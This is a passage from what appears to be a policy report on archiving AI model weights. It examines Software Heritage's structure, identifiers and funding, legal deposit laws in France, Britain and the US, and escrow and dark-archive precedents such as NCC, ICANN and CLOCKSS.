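Computer scientists Roberto Di Cosmo and Stefano Zacchiroli began planning the archive in 2014 because people were preserving the web but neglecting source code. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, launched it publicly on June 30, 2016. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, signed a partnership with Inria in April 2017 and hosted the archive's public opening in June 2018, according to Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025*.

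Software Heritage is not a legal entity. Since 2018, the Inria Foundation has held its money in a *fondation abritée*, or sheltered fund. Under French law, such a fund has its own name and purpose, but the host foundation owns the money and signs the contracts. The founders did not have to run a separate charity, but the arrangement tied the archive to its host. In June 2025, Software Heritage announced that it needed a more autonomous structure to keep its operations stable and let its decisions keep pace with technology (Software Heritage, 2025). A new Advisory Board is to help settle the organization's legal structure, sustainable economic model, team, partnerships and public message.

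The board has 14 members, including people from Amazon, the Eclipse Foundation and Cornell University, and four with ties to Inria. The clearest decisions so far are the board's appointment and the UNESCO partnership, which was renewed with a new five-year program, according to Software Heritage's *Takeaways* (2026). In January 2026, Software Heritage (2026) still described independence as a future goal. That month, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Software Heritage* (2026), an entry in a registry of open technology, listed Inria and its foundation as the owners. In March, Software Heritage (2026) still named the Inria Foundation as its host.

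Software Heritage has long planned to become independent. Its *Sponsorship program*, written when the archive had about 6 billion files, less than a quarter of today's number, promises that the project will "soon" become an independent charity. The delay has done little visible damage, since a change of owner hardly matters to people whose code is public anyway. But developers who had entrusted secret weights to one institution might well refuse to let another take them over. An archive of AI models should therefore settle its legal form before it accepts any models.

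### How the archive collects and identifies code

Software Heritage collects code using programs called listers, which list the projects on a hosting site, and loaders, which copy each project with its development history. Di Cosmo (2026), in *Software Heritage*, counts more than 5,000 platforms among the sources. Anyone can also ask the archive to save a particular project immediately, and some research repositories deposit code directly.

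The loader then fits each project into a single enormous graph:

1. It computes a hash for every file. If the archive already has a file with that hash, it adds a link to the existing copy and doesn't store another.
2. It describes each folder as a list of names and hashes, then hashes the list.
3. It does the same for each commit, which is a saved step in a project's history. The commit's record contains the hash of the main folder, the author, the date and the hash of the previous commit.
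4. It records which commits and releases it found at a given address on a given day, and hashes that record too.

Programmers call this a Merkle graph. As in the tree of hashes in a proof of retrievability, each hash depends on everything below it. If someone changes a single character in an old file, the hashes of the file, its folder, its commit and every later commit change.

The graph has about 50 billion nodes and a trillion links, and researchers can follow the links in both directions. Di Cosmo demonstrates this with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. He computes the hash of a file from a vulnerable version, looks up every project that contains it, and finds a commit from February 2016 that still included the file.

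The hashes also serve as citations. A SWHID (Software Hash Identifier) begins with "swh:1:", followed by a three-letter code for the type of object and a 40-character hash. A citation can also include the file's original address or point to specific lines, such as 17 lines of the Apollo 11 landing software. A reader can check the citation by hashing a copy of the file from any source, even if Software Heritage has disappeared. A DOI, by contrast, works only while someone maintains a register of addresses. The International Organization for Standardization published the SWHID as ISO/IEC 18670 on April 23, 2025.

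SWHIDs use SHA-1, an older hashing method with a weakness that matters more for models than for code. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker must prepare both files, which an ordinary programmer is unlikely to do. But a developer that wanted to mislead auditors could in theory prepare two versions of a model with the same hash and register one of them. An archive of weights can keep the design of the SWHID but use SHA-256.

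### Size, mirrors and removal

The archive had 28 billion distinct files in March 2026. Inria (2026) reports that over five years the number of files rose from 11 billion to 27 billion, and the number of projects from 168 million to 423 million. Di Cosmo put the archive's storage at about 3 petabytes in May 2026, which is the size of 1,500 two-terabyte models, so an institution much smaller than a national library can manage the storage an archive of models would need.

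Partner institutions run complete copies of the archive, which Software Heritage calls mirrors. ENEA, an Italian research agency, opened the first in Bologna in December 2023, and GRNET, a Greek technology agency, followed in September 2025. In January 2026, the University of Duisburg-Essen was preparing a German mirror, and IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, agreed to set up a Spanish one. Because each partner runs its own copy, the network should withstand an outage better than the British Library's partners did in 2023, if the mirrors can keep working when the main site is down.

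An independent copy also protects the record from changes by the developers themselves. Git, the most common program for tracking changes to code, lets people rewrite a project's history, and hosting sites don't keep the old version. *Software Heritage sponsor meeting* (Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a study of 111 million projects that the archive had copied at least twice, with differences between the copies. About 1.1 percent had an altered history. The alterations included changes to some 800,000 license files on main branches, which could hide that users once had broader rights. AI developers can just as easily edit a model's description or the list of its known faults, and dated outside copies would show what they had changed.

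The same persistence is a problem when authors have a good reason to delete something. The study found 13 million removals of files whose names or locations referred to secrets, such as passwords and private keys. Zacchiroli warns that the archived copies persist, so the owners have to replace the keys as well as delete them. This works for a password, which is useless to a thief once the owner changes it, but the owner of stolen model weights has no similar way to make them useless.

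Software Heritage considers legal requests to take material down, but each mirror has its own copy, so the mirror's operator must delete the file too. If an archive deletes a file but keeps the record of the folder that held it, the file's hash still shows that the file existed and lets others recognize a copy. An archive of models could use this to keep a public record of weights that it had to destroy.

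Software Heritage's *Annual Report 2024* sets out an ethical charter under which everyone who uses the data should avoid harm, respect privacy and not spread sensitive information. This seems reasonable for public code, but it depends on strangers choosing to comply.

### Who pays for it

Inria funded the launch of Software Heritage. Makery's *Software Heritage* (2016) cites a French newspaper's report that the institute had set aside €500,000 a year for three years. The 2025 activity report includes no budget, so Inria's current share of the funding is hard to judge, but the institute still hosts the team of about 20.

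The remaining money comes from a long list of sponsors, most of them companies, research bodies and universities. Their contributions can be estimated by combining the minimum fees in the sponsorship program with the names in Software Heritage's *Sponsors* as the list stood in mid-2026:

| Tier | Minimum per year | Sponsors | Total at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | €250,000 | 3 | €750,000 |
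| Platinum | €100,000 | 5 | €500,000 |
| Gold | €50,000 | 3 | €150,000 |
| Silver | €25,000 | 6 | €150,000 |
| Bronze | €10,000 | 5 | €50,000 |
| All tiers | | 22 | €1,600,000 |

This estimate of sponsorship income is rough, because some sponsors may pay more than the minimum and others may have negotiated a discount. It comes to €80,000 per team member, which would probably cover salaries and leave little for machines. Software Heritage therefore still seems to need funding from Inria and project grants.

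French public bodies and universities account for roughly a quarter of the estimate. CNRS, the national research center, joined at €100,000 a year. The National Fund for Open Science gave €450,000 for 2020 to 2023, according to Ouvrir la Science's *Research Data Alliance and Software Heritage supported by SCOSS* (2024). SCOSS is a coalition that selects services useful to open science and asks libraries to support them. After SCOSS chose it, Software Heritage asked libraries for annual donations over three years. Its fee table lists library memberships at €2,000 to €50,000 a year. Consortia in Canada, Switzerland, Australia and France have brought in groups of universities. Seven Canadian universities share one Silver sponsorship, or about €3,600 each at the minimum fee.

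Grants are larger but are tied to specific work. The Sloan Foundation's *Inria Fondation* (2025) records a $575,000 grant for tools that help universities track the software their researchers write. The grant pays for staff and new features that Software Heritage already wanted, but it isn't a general contribution to storage.

Most of this income is short-term. An ordinary sponsorship lasts one year, and the list of sponsors includes a "hall of fame" of 14 apparently former supporters, including Intel, Hugging Face and the University of Bologna. Reserves were once thin. KPMG's *Rapport du commissaire aux comptes sur les comptes annuels*, which covers the Inria Foundation's 2019 accounts, shows that unspent money earmarked for Software Heritage rose that year from €66,029 to €303,636, equal to about seven months of Inria's launch budget. The foundation also warned that existing sponsors might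 not renew because of the pandemic. Software Heritage got through this, and it has mentioned an endowment as one way to secure its future. An archive of weights would need an endowment sooner, because volunteers could not simply take over the collection if the money ran out.

### Training AI on the archive

A complete collection of public code is very useful for training language models to write programs. Software Heritage did not plan for this, but companies started asking. In October 2023 it published three principles for acceptable use, which Software Heritage's *Membership Program Source Code & AI* reprints:

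- The developer must release the resulting model under a suitable open license, with the documentation and tools needed to use it.
- The developer must identify the initial training data taken from the archive fully and precisely, for example by publishing the SWHIDs.
- Where possible, authors should have a way to exclude their code before training begins.

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow trained StarCoder2, a code-writing model from 2024, on a subset of GitHub projects that the archive had preserved, so at least some developers can work with the conditions. The conditions may not restrain others, since a company that wants to keep its model closed can collect most of the same code from GitHub. The third principle also gives authors limited protection. It lets them object to training, but Software Heritage has already copied their code without asking, and thephrase "where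 possible" gives the model's developer a lot of discretion.

CodeCommons, a two-year project that began in 2025 with French government funding, is meant to make the principles easier to follow. Research teams in France and Italy are adding information to the archive about programming languages, licenses, known security flaws and the discussions around each project. Developers could then build smaller and better training sets, such as one limited to recent Python code with permissive licenses and no known security flaws. The teams are also working on attribution, which would show users which existing programs a model's code resembles. In an early test of whether the archive can handle such large jobs, a computing cluster in Grenoble read 30,000 files a second.

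The second principle is the most interesting for anyone preserving models. If a developer publishes the SWHIDs of the code in its training data, historians have an exact record of that code, and the archive of models needs to store only the list. A historian in 2050 can then check whether a model was trained on a certain program by looking up the program's hash. This works only for code, though, and the developers of the best closed models rarely disclose their training data in any detail.

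### What would work for weights

Software Heritage already holds part of what an archive of models needs, because much of the code that models run on is public, including PyTorch and many of the programs for open-weight models. An archive of models could cite the exact version of each program by its SWHID. Since 2019, Guix, a system for installing software, has automatically fetched source code from Software Heritage when the original site fails.

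An archive of closed weights could also have mirrors, but fewer than Software Heritage, which can accept any competent institution that offers to run one. The archive would have to refuse most offers because of the risk of theft.

Software Heritage's mixed funding seems worth copying, as does its recent agreement with the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software. Under the agreement, Software Heritage will systematically archive the projects that the agency supports (Software Heritage, 2026). Governments that pay for the training of AI models could similarly make deposit a standard condition of funding. This would not cover privately funded models from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would give a new archive an initial collection.

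A neutral host is harder to find than Software Heritage's example suggests. Inria calls the archive neutral and noncommercial, but also a strategic infrastructure for digital sovereignty, by which French officials largely mean less dependence on foreign technology. Its hall of fame includes the French defense procurement agency. This matters little when everyone can download the whole collection, but an American company would surely hesitate to give its weights to an institute of the French state, and its own government might forbid it. UNESCO's support gives the project international standing, but UNESCO doesn't own or run the archive. For secret weights, neutrality would depend on who controls the building, the keys and the staff.

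The crawler cannot collect closed models. Software Heritage never has to negotiate with the owners of the projects it copies, and any one of them could complain without endangering the collection. An archive of frontier models, the most capable of their time, would depend on a few companies, and each could refuse to deposit its models or insist on its own terms.

Storing identical files once would not save an archive of models much space either. Programmers often copy one another's files, and ordinary code is repetitive. With the universities of Pisa and Milan, Software Heritage compressed the code in five major languages from 78 terabytes to 3. Each frontier model has its own weights, which look nearly random and compress far less. Shared files also make related programs easy to trace. Researchers used them to find 1.7 million copies of projects that might have inherited known security flaws.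 Comparing hashes would not reveal that one model derives from another, because further training can change weights throughout the file.

Finally, open access is the purpose of Software Heritage, but it would be a serious mistake for dangerous model weights. Zacchiroli's team has faced a mild version of this conflict. Its search for security flaws could produce a public list of vulnerable projects, though their maintainers can at least repair the code. In January, the team asked its sponsors whether it should offer such a list and how to warn the maintainers responsibly.

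### Money from AI companies

Companies that develop AI already provide much of Software Heritage's funding. IBM, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory behind the Falcon models, are the only members of the Diamond tier. Huawei, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub are in lower tiers. If each pays the minimum fee for its tier, these six contribute €925,000, or 58 percent of the estimated total. Diamond members can participate in an advisory board, and a separate program for AI companies offered a seat on the "Strategic Advisory Board" for more than €250,000 a year.

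There is little sign that this money has bought favorable treatment. None of the 14 members of the new Advisory Board comes from the three Diamond sponsors, though one is an engineer at Amazon. Software Heritage announced both the board and the sponsorship of Amazon's cloud business in June 2025. More importantly, Google and Microsoft have remained sponsors even though both sell closed models and the first training principle goes against their interests. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the principle has almost no effect on them. Microsoft, for example, owns GitHub and hardly needs anyone's permission to find code.

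An archive of models would face much greater pressure because the same company would supply the models, fund part of the archive and be the subject of the research. Suppose an auditor wanted to test whether a retired model had given dangerous medical advice, while its developer was facing lawsuits alleging that it had. Managers who knew that a quarter of their budget and all future deposits depended on the developer might turn the auditor away without being asked, citing a long queue or an incomplete application.

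I doubt that the archive should refuse the companies' money altogether, though that would be the cleanest answer. Developers create the need for the archive and can easily afford to fund it, while libraries paying a few thousand euros a year cannot. A better approach would be for each developer to pay a fixed sum when it deposits a model, based on the size of the files and the expected cost of access. The archive could put this money in an endowment, so the developer could later withhold only its next model. The developer should also have no say over who may study the models already deposited, and no seat on the body that decides.

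## Legal deposit in national libraries

Legal deposit has long given national libraries a power over publishers that Software Heritage does not have over companies with closed models. Anyone who publishes a work in a country must give a copy to one or more designated libraries, normally for free. Over the centuries, governments have extended this duty from printed books to software and websites. It may already cover models that anyone can download, but almost certainly not the closed models that are hardest to preserve.

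### France, from 1537 to the web

King Francis I created legal deposit with the Ordinance of Montpellier of December 28, 1537, which required printers and booksellers to give the royal library a copy of the books they put on sale. According to Hugonet (2026), *Rapport d’information sur l’immobilier de la Bibliothèque nationale de France*, a Senate report on the national library's buildings, the king wanted to control printing as well as enrich his library. The Revolution abolished the duty in 1790, and an imperial decree made it compulsory again in 1810. Later laws extended it to photographs and sound recordings in 1925, video in 1975 and software in 1992.

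In the 1980s, an official report, *Rapport sur le fonctionnement du dépôt légal*, advised the French government against collecting computer products for the time being, but Parliament decided to include them. The Journal officiel's *LOI n° 92-546 du 20 juin 1992 relative au dépôt légal* (1992) required the deposit of software packages, databases, "expert systems and other products of artificial intelligence". (Expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.) The duty covered only products distributed on a physical medium, such as a floppy disk. France therefore had legal deposit for AI products thirty years before ChatGPT. The current text, which Hugonet reprints, keeps the physical-medium condition but mentions only software and databases.

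Vayssade's *Les documents informatiques* described the new legal deposit scheme in March 1994. Publishers had to deposit every database, but lawmakers thought a sample of software was enough. A committee of experts was to set the criteria for selecting it. The library needed machines to read what it received, possibly including game consoles, and accepted only products for microcomputers. An archive of AI models would have to make similar choices, because it could not keep every variant of every model, and the hardware needed to run them costs far more than a game console.

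In 2006, France extended legal deposit to the web, and the law now covers "messages of any kind" communicated electronically to the public. The Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF) collects French sites with robots, without needing the owners' permission. A site counts as French if it has a .fr address, a French organization runs it, its registrant lives in France, or it was produced there. According to the BnF's *Understanding web legal deposit*, an annual broad crawl samples as many sites as possible, and librarians choose tens of thousands of others for special attention. The broad crawl reached 5.8 million domains in 2022, about 60 percent of the French web. Archimag's *En 30 ans, la BnF a archivé 64 milliards de pages web* (2026) puts the whole collection at about 2,800 terabytes, the size of 1,400 two-terabyte AI models. Only accredited researchers can consult it, at individual workstations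 in the BnF's buildings and about twenty regional libraries.

The harvesting robots have trouble with sites that do more than display pages. The BnF's *Elargissement et sélectivité du dépôt légal de la cartographie numérique* (2025), a presentation on digital maps, shows them failing at forms, paywalls and interactive maps. An interactive map is a bit like a chatbot, because a server sends most of the content only in response to a user's request, so a copy of the page misses most of it. When harvesting is impossible, the BnF can demand the data directly from the publisher. France's national mapping agency has delivered data this way for about 15 years.

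A law of December 30, 2021 would make direct delivery the general rule for digital publications. It also applies to importers, which the BnF takes to include French subsidiaries of foreign publishers that distribute data in France. The law needed an implementing decree, which the BnF expected to take effect in January 2026. In November 2025, CNIG (2025), a French council on geographic data, was still working from a draft, and in May 2026 Hugonet described the decree as still to come. By then, more than four years had passed since the law, longer than any model in the earlier table of withdrawals stayed on sale.

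### Reading rooms and embargoes in the United Kingdom

British legal deposit goes back to statutes of 1662 and 1710, according to the Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Guidance on the Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* (2013). Six libraries benefit from it: the British Library, the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the university libraries of Oxford and Cambridge, and Trinity College Dublin. The *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003* allowed ministers to extend the duty to digital works, and they did so with the *Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013*.

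British libraries also use robots to collect most websites. If a site has a login page, the library gives the publisher a month's notice, and the robot's visit then counts as a request for the works behind the page. A publisher and a library can agree on direct delivery instead, in which case the publisher must also supply any program needed to access the work, along with the public manuals. A similar rule would be useful for models, since it would require a deposit of weights to include the tokenizer and inference code.

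Readers get access only on library premises, and *User access*, a page on the libraries' shared website, confirms that they cannot log in from home. A library must wait at least seven days before showing a new online work to anyone, and can then show it on only one terminal at a time. The University of Cambridge forbids readers to download anything, take screenshots or photograph the screen. They may print one chapter or 5 percent of a book, whichever is greater.

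A developer worried about theft would like these rules, which come close to controlled access. The limit of one reader at a time also suits a large model, because each library would need only one set of chips. The rules are much less suitable for research. An auditor who asks a model 10,000 questions needs to save the answers to analyze them. The auditor could perhaps join a library project, because the libraries can use deposited works for their own noncommercial research, and the regulations treat people acting on a library's behalf as part of the library.

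Copyright owners can also ask the library to embargo a work, withholding it from readers for up to three years per request. The library must agree if it has reasonable grounds to think that access would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The owner can renew the embargo under the same test, and the regulations set no limit on renewals. A developer could therefore keep a model closed for decades while the library held the files.

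The test for granting an embargo is wrong for dangerous models because it is based on the owner's interests, and only the owner can request one. If a retired model could help someone build a weapon and its developer had gone out of business, there might be nobody left to make the request. The library could presumably still turn readers away, but no rule specifies when it should. It could not destroy the model, because the regulations require it to keep at least one version of every deposited work.

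### Redacted source code at the US Copyright Office

In the United States, a software deposit can satisfy the law without including enough code to run the program. American software owners need to register their copyright before they can sue for infringement, and registration requires a deposit. The Copyright Office normally asks for only the first 25 and last 25 pages of the source code. If the code contains trade secrets, the owner can either black out parts of those pages, as long as more remains visible than hidden, or submit the first ten and last ten pages with nothing blacked out.

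Nobody could rebuild a large program from this. A similar rule for weights would be even less useful. If a printed page holds 750 weights, the deposit would contain:

50 pages × 750 weights = 37,500 weights

That is about one in 27 million for a model with a trillion parameters. The rule is reasonable for its purpose, which is to identify the program the owner claims. But a hash identifies a model better and reveals less, and neither preserves the model. Developers would very likely ask for a similar rule if a government proposed compulsory deposit of models. A deposit law for models should therefore require a complete copy, which the library must run at least once before accepting delivery.

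Legal deposit in the usual sense also requires American publishers to give copies of their works to the Library of Congress. In 2023, however, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not demand free physical copies of books from Valancourt Books, a small publisher in Virginia, because that took private property without compensation. American developers would surely raise the same objection about model weights, which are worth far more than the books in that case. The government might have to pay them or offer something else in return.

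### How the rules would apply to three models

Suppose Mistral releases an open-weight model from Paris. It has clearly made the weights available to the public, and the French law on electronic communication seems broad enough to cover them. Mistral's best defense would be the older clause on software, which requires deposit only for copies on a physical medium. That defense is weak if weights are data that a program reads, but stronger if a court regards them as part of the program. Location is also a difficulty, because Mistral distributes its models largely through Hugging Face, which doesn't have a French address. The BnF would therefore have to rely on the rule about sites produced in France. As the publisher, Mistral would owe the deposit, and the BnF could download the files or demand delivery if its robots failed. It would be enough to pass a small amendment that named model weights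 in the law, dropped the physical-medium condition for them, and also required the tokenizer, configuration and inference code.

An online work counts as published in Britain if it is on a British domain or if any of the publisher's activities in creating or publishing it take place there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google's open-weight Gemma models would probably count. It is less certain that weights are a "work", since no person wrote them. Ministers could probably settle this through regulations, which need the approval of both Houses of Parliament but not a new Act.

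A model that the public can reach only through an app or an API, such as Claude, is much harder to fit into either law. The British Act defines publication as issuing copies to the public, and includes making a work available through "an electronic retrieval system". Claude's subscribers get answers but never the weights, unlike a journal's subscribers, who can get the articles. A library could argue that a chatbot is a retrieval system and that the model is the work behind it, but the developer has at most published the answers. A robot would collect a chat page and perhaps a few replies. The clause about programs needed to access a work doesn't help, because for online works it applies only when the publisher has agreed to direct delivery.

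France's plans for interactive maps are a closer precedent for AI models. The BnF expects to receive the maps and, where necessary, their linked programs, and has considered preserving them as virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers. A French subsidiary that distributed a foreign model might count as its importer. Still, a court would probably not let a library stretch a rule about maps to obtain a company's most valuable secret.

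Both countries would need to state explicitly that offering the public a service that runs on a model counts as publishing the model. They would also have to list the files to be deposited and set a deadline. Britain defines publication in the Act itself, so new regulations would not be enough. Ministers also may not make deposit regulations that unreasonably prejudice publishers' interests, and a demand for closed weights could easily do so. Depositing a model when it is retired would harm the developer less than depositing it at launch, provided the developer had registered a hash at launch.

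A model that a company uses only internally is unpublished under both laws, so no library can demand a copy. French law requires only that a work reach "a public", and a deputy once asked in the Assemblée nationale whether associations had to deposit newsletters meant for their own members, but employees using a tool at work are hardly a public. To cover such models, a government would have to require deposit once a model is trained or used, perhaps above a certain amount of computing power. Such a rule would be closer to safety regulation than to library law. Anthropic's voluntary promise goes further than either law because it covers models in significant internal use.

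### National libraries and AI models so far

No national library appears to collect AI models through legal deposit, and none seems to have publicly proposed or refused to do so. The BnF has collected web pages about AI every year since 2020, covering topics from scientific applications to art and literature, according to its *L'intelligence artificielle sur le web* (2021). Historians will be able to use this collection to study what people wrote about the models of the time, but not to test the models.

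Libraries are currently more concerned with the use of their collections for AI than with collecting AI models. *Guide juridique sur l’utilisation des données patrimoniales dans le cadre de l’IA* (Codant, Musitelli and colleagues, 2026) explains the law on training models with heritage material. The Conference of European National Librarians is surveying its members about text datasets for AI (CENL, *Text Datasets and AI Models*, 2026). Some libraries also build their own models. *Sweden’s National Library Turns Page to AI to Parse Centuries of Data* (Price, 2023) relays an account of Swedish language models trained on the library's collection of nearly 26 petabytes, built up largely through legal deposit. Norway's national library also provides language models. These two libraries would be sensible places to try a deposit scheme for models, since they already employ people who can run a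 model and check that it works.

### Enforcement, money and avoidance

The great advantage of legal deposit is that it is compulsory. If a publisher fails to deliver a work, a British library can ask a court to order delivery. The court may instead make the publisher pay up to the cost of remedying the failure, which for a book is roughly the price of a copy. Nobody sells copies of closed weights, so only an order to deliver would get the library a closed model. In France, deliberate evasion can lead to an order to comply and a fine of up to €75,000, which would be negligible for a company that spends billions on training.

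National libraries also last much longer than AI companies, and taxpayers fund them. The BnF must keep deposited works indefinitely, and with a budget of €291.9 million for 2026, it could probably afford to store models. Its web archive held 2,000 terabytes at the end of 2023, according to the BnF's *Charte documentaire 2025* (2025), so it has since grown by nearly 300 terabytes a year, enough to hold about 140 two-terabyte models.

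The buildings are in worse condition. Hugonet reports that 55 percent of the equipment at the BnF's main site was in a critical or very critical state in 2025, and that staff sometimes take parts from broken machines to repair more important ones. A full renovation would cost €527.6 million. The library is unlikely to disappear, but it would struggle to add a room full of AI chips that use a lot of power.

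Security is a bigger problem, because reading-room rules can stop a visitor with a memory stick but not a foreign intelligence service. The National Library of Scotland's *Legal deposit explained* acknowledges that the 2023 cyberattack on the British Library disrupted collecting across the shared system. Each of the six British deposit libraries can also ask for its own copy. With the invented 1 percent yearly chance of theft per copy used earlier, six copies would carry an 84 percent risk of at least one theft over 30 years. A law covering closed weights should name a single, specially protected library. It would also have to account for one of the six being in another country.

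Developers could avoid the duty too. A company that builds its models entirely in California and offers them from a .com address does not publish them in the United Kingdom, even if it has many British subscribers. Having a research team in London could mean that it does, so a strict law would give the company a reason to move the team. The company could also block British users, because the regulations exempt online works available only outside the country. In France, a duty on importers would encourage companies to serve French customers from an office in Ireland. An EU-wide rule would be harder to avoid, since few developers would give up that market to keep from handing over a retired model.

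Open-weight models are the obvious ones for a library to collect first. The library would not have to worry about theft and would need little or no new law. It would also gain experience in checking, storing and running models before anyone trusted it with secret ones.

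## Escrow agents and dark archives

A contract might compel a developer to hand over closed weights where no law does. Software companies have used escrow for decades. A supplier leaves secret material with a neutral third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions. A dark archive does much the same for a whole community, storing material but opening it to users only after a defined event, such as a publisher's closure. Under both arrangements somebody eventually gets a copy, and an archive of models would have to change that.

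### How software escrow works

A business that licenses a program normally gets only the version that computers run. The supplier keeps the source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program, so the customer may have no way to maintain it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Under an escrow contract, an agent holds a copy of the code to protect the customer.

The standard contracts of the British agent NCC give the supplier 30 days to make the first deposit, and NCC asks for replacements at set intervals, according to a guide from Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* covers any updates licensed to the customer. Source code alone is rarely enough. *Guidance on Source Code Escrow* (2025), from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, has suppliers deposit the current version, all future versions,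 and details of every software tool and driver needed to develop and support the program.

The customer can also pay the agent to test the deposit. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* lists five tests. The last column of this table suggests what each might involve for a language model.

| Test | What the agent does with software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Checks that the files open, contain no viruses and come with any decryption keys | Open the weight files and compute their hashes |
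| Level 1 | Looks for build instructions and lists the tools and hardware needed | List the tokenizer, code and chips needed |
| Level 2 | Rebuilds the program from the deposit | Get an answer using only the deposited files |
| Level 3 | Compares the rebuilt program with the customer's copy | Compare the answers with those of the public service |
| Level 4 | Runs the program through a series of tests | Repeat published test results |

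Many deposits fail these tests. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (April 2009) reported that 66 percent of deposits were incomplete and 92 percent needed more input from programmers. Its undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives the first figure as over 76 percent and adds that 38 percent of deposits had no build or configuration instructions. Iron Mountain was selling the tests, and customers may have sent in the deposits they trusted least, so the share of all deposits that are incomplete could well be lower.

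Most of these gaps seem to be accidental. Developers leave out a tool because it is already on their own computers, or a page of instructions because everyone in the office knows the steps. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* describes a problem that is harder to fix, which is that a product may contain parts from other companies, such as a spell checker, that the supplier has no right to deposit. A frontier developer could easily have both problems, since its inference code probably relies on internal tools and on software licensed from chipmakers.

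### Trigger events and releases

The contract also defines the trigger events that oblige the agent to hand over the code. Out-Law (2010) lists four in NCC's standard contract: the supplier goes out of business, decides to stop trading, fails to maintain the software as promised, or sells the rights to a company that does not take over the escrow obligations. Some contracts add others, such as the death or departure of a founder.

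When a customer asks for the code, the agent gives the supplier a chance to object. If the supplier doesn't respond, the customer gets the code. If the supplier does object, the agent generally waits for joint instructions or an order from a judge or arbitrator, according to Iron Mountain's *IDG research*. NCC Group's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) reports that arbitrators had to settle only 0.688 percent of releases in two decades.

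The customer may then use the code only as its negotiated rights allow. One publishing company hired engineers from its failed supplier and continued to develop the product. A healthcare organization even got permission to make a new product from the code. More than half of the companies that NCC Group asked about recent releases had hired the failed supplier's former programmers. This suggests that an archive of models should keep a list of people who know how each model ran.

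Releases are uncommon too. In 2008, NCC made "no more than about 50 a year" from 8,000 agreements, or roughly 0.6 percent. In the recession of 2009 the number rose by 150 percent, to perhaps 125. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubted that customers needed escrow, partly because releases are so rare. That objection is weaker for something irreplaceable, but the low rate is also a problem for historians. If a deposit is released only when a company fails, they may never see the models of a company that does well.

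Escrow agents can be sold or become insolvent. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business in 2021, and its escrow arm, Escode, took on the customers of another agent, World Escrow, after that company became insolvent in 2024. In May 2026, NCC Group sold Escode to funds managed by TDR Capital in a deal valued at £275 million (NCC Group, *Completion of the sale of Escode*, 2026). A customer who signed with Iron Mountain in 2020 has therefore seen the agent's owner change twice. Few customers would mind this for a payroll program, but a developer that had deposited frontier model weights would want a say in who buys the agent.

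### Registry data and ICANN

The internet's naming system uses escrow to protect the public rather than one customer. A registry runs a domain ending such as .com and keeps the master list of names under it. If the list disappeared, websites and email could stop working. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, therefore requires registries for generic endings to use escrow (*Base Registry Agreement*, 2026, clause 2.3).

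ICANN (2007) described rules that required a registry to deposit all its data every week and the changes every day. ICANN's *Data Escrow Requirements* (2009), a draft for later contracts, calls for an independent agent and makes ICANN a third-party beneficiary, so ICANN can enforce the contract between the registry and the agent. If a registry fails, the data goes to another operator, which keeps the service running, rather than to the people who hold domain names. ICANN first brought in an emergency operator in December 2017, for the top-level domain .wed.

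ICANN was slower with registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. RegisterFly, a large one, collapsed in 2007 and left many customers struggling to keep their names. According to ICANNWiki's *Data Escrow*, ICANN then began enforcing its escrow program more strictly, chose Iron Mountain to run it, and expected every registrar to enroll within six months.

This is the best precedent for the final step of an escrow for weights, because the material goes to a competent successor rather than to everyone who depended on it. ICANN also has leverage, since no registry can operate without its contract. A government could get some of that leverage by making escrow a condition of large public purchases of AI. It should expect resistance. VITA's *Source code escrow* warns agencies that suppliers will challenge such clauses even for ordinary software.

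### CLOCKSS and the journal *Heterocycles*

CLOCKSS (Controlled LOCKSS, from "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a nonprofit dark archive of scholarly publications. It contains 65 million articles and 586,900 books, according to CLOCKSS's *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations*. Twelve libraries in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region each hold a complete copy and continually check and repair it.

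Publishers and libraries share the cost of CLOCKSS. Under its *Participating Publisher Agreement* (2024), a publisher paid between $265 and $31,455 for 2025, depending on its revenue, plus 25 cents for most new articles. Libraries pay according to their materials budgets. The two groups have equal numbers of seats on the board, so the publishers that supply the collection cannot outvote its future users.

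The CLOCKSS board can open a title if the owner consents, or if no publisher has offered it for six consecutive months. In the second case, the board must first try at least twice to contact the publisher. CLOCKSS's *Bylaws of the Digital Distributed Community Archive* (2024) require 75 percent of all directors to vote for release, with no more than two against. On a board of 25, the original size, that means 19 votes in favor, and any three directors can block it. Once the board opens a title, anyone can read it for free under an open license.

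*Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal founded in 1973, tested these rules. Its publisher, the Japan Institute of Heterocyclic Chemistry, took all the papers offline in late 2023 with little warning, while libraries were still subscribing. The publisher had joined CLOCKSS in 2011, so the archive had a complete set. *Time to update the CLOCKSS?* (2024) criticized the delay on June 11, when the journal had been offline for at least 193 days. CLOCKSS opened about 18,000 articles from all 106 volumes on June 25, and the University of Edinburgh now hosts them.

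The publisher then took legal action against CLOCKSS, Chemistry World reported. No outcome appears to be public. This may have been the first release against a publisher's wishes, because CLOCKSS's undated *Extracting Triggered Content* says that publishers had requested every release up to then. The dispute suggests that any archive that opens material without consent needs a legal budget as well as a good contract. Still, the archive served its purpose, because readers regained access to half a century of chemistry literature about seven months after the publisher withdrew it.

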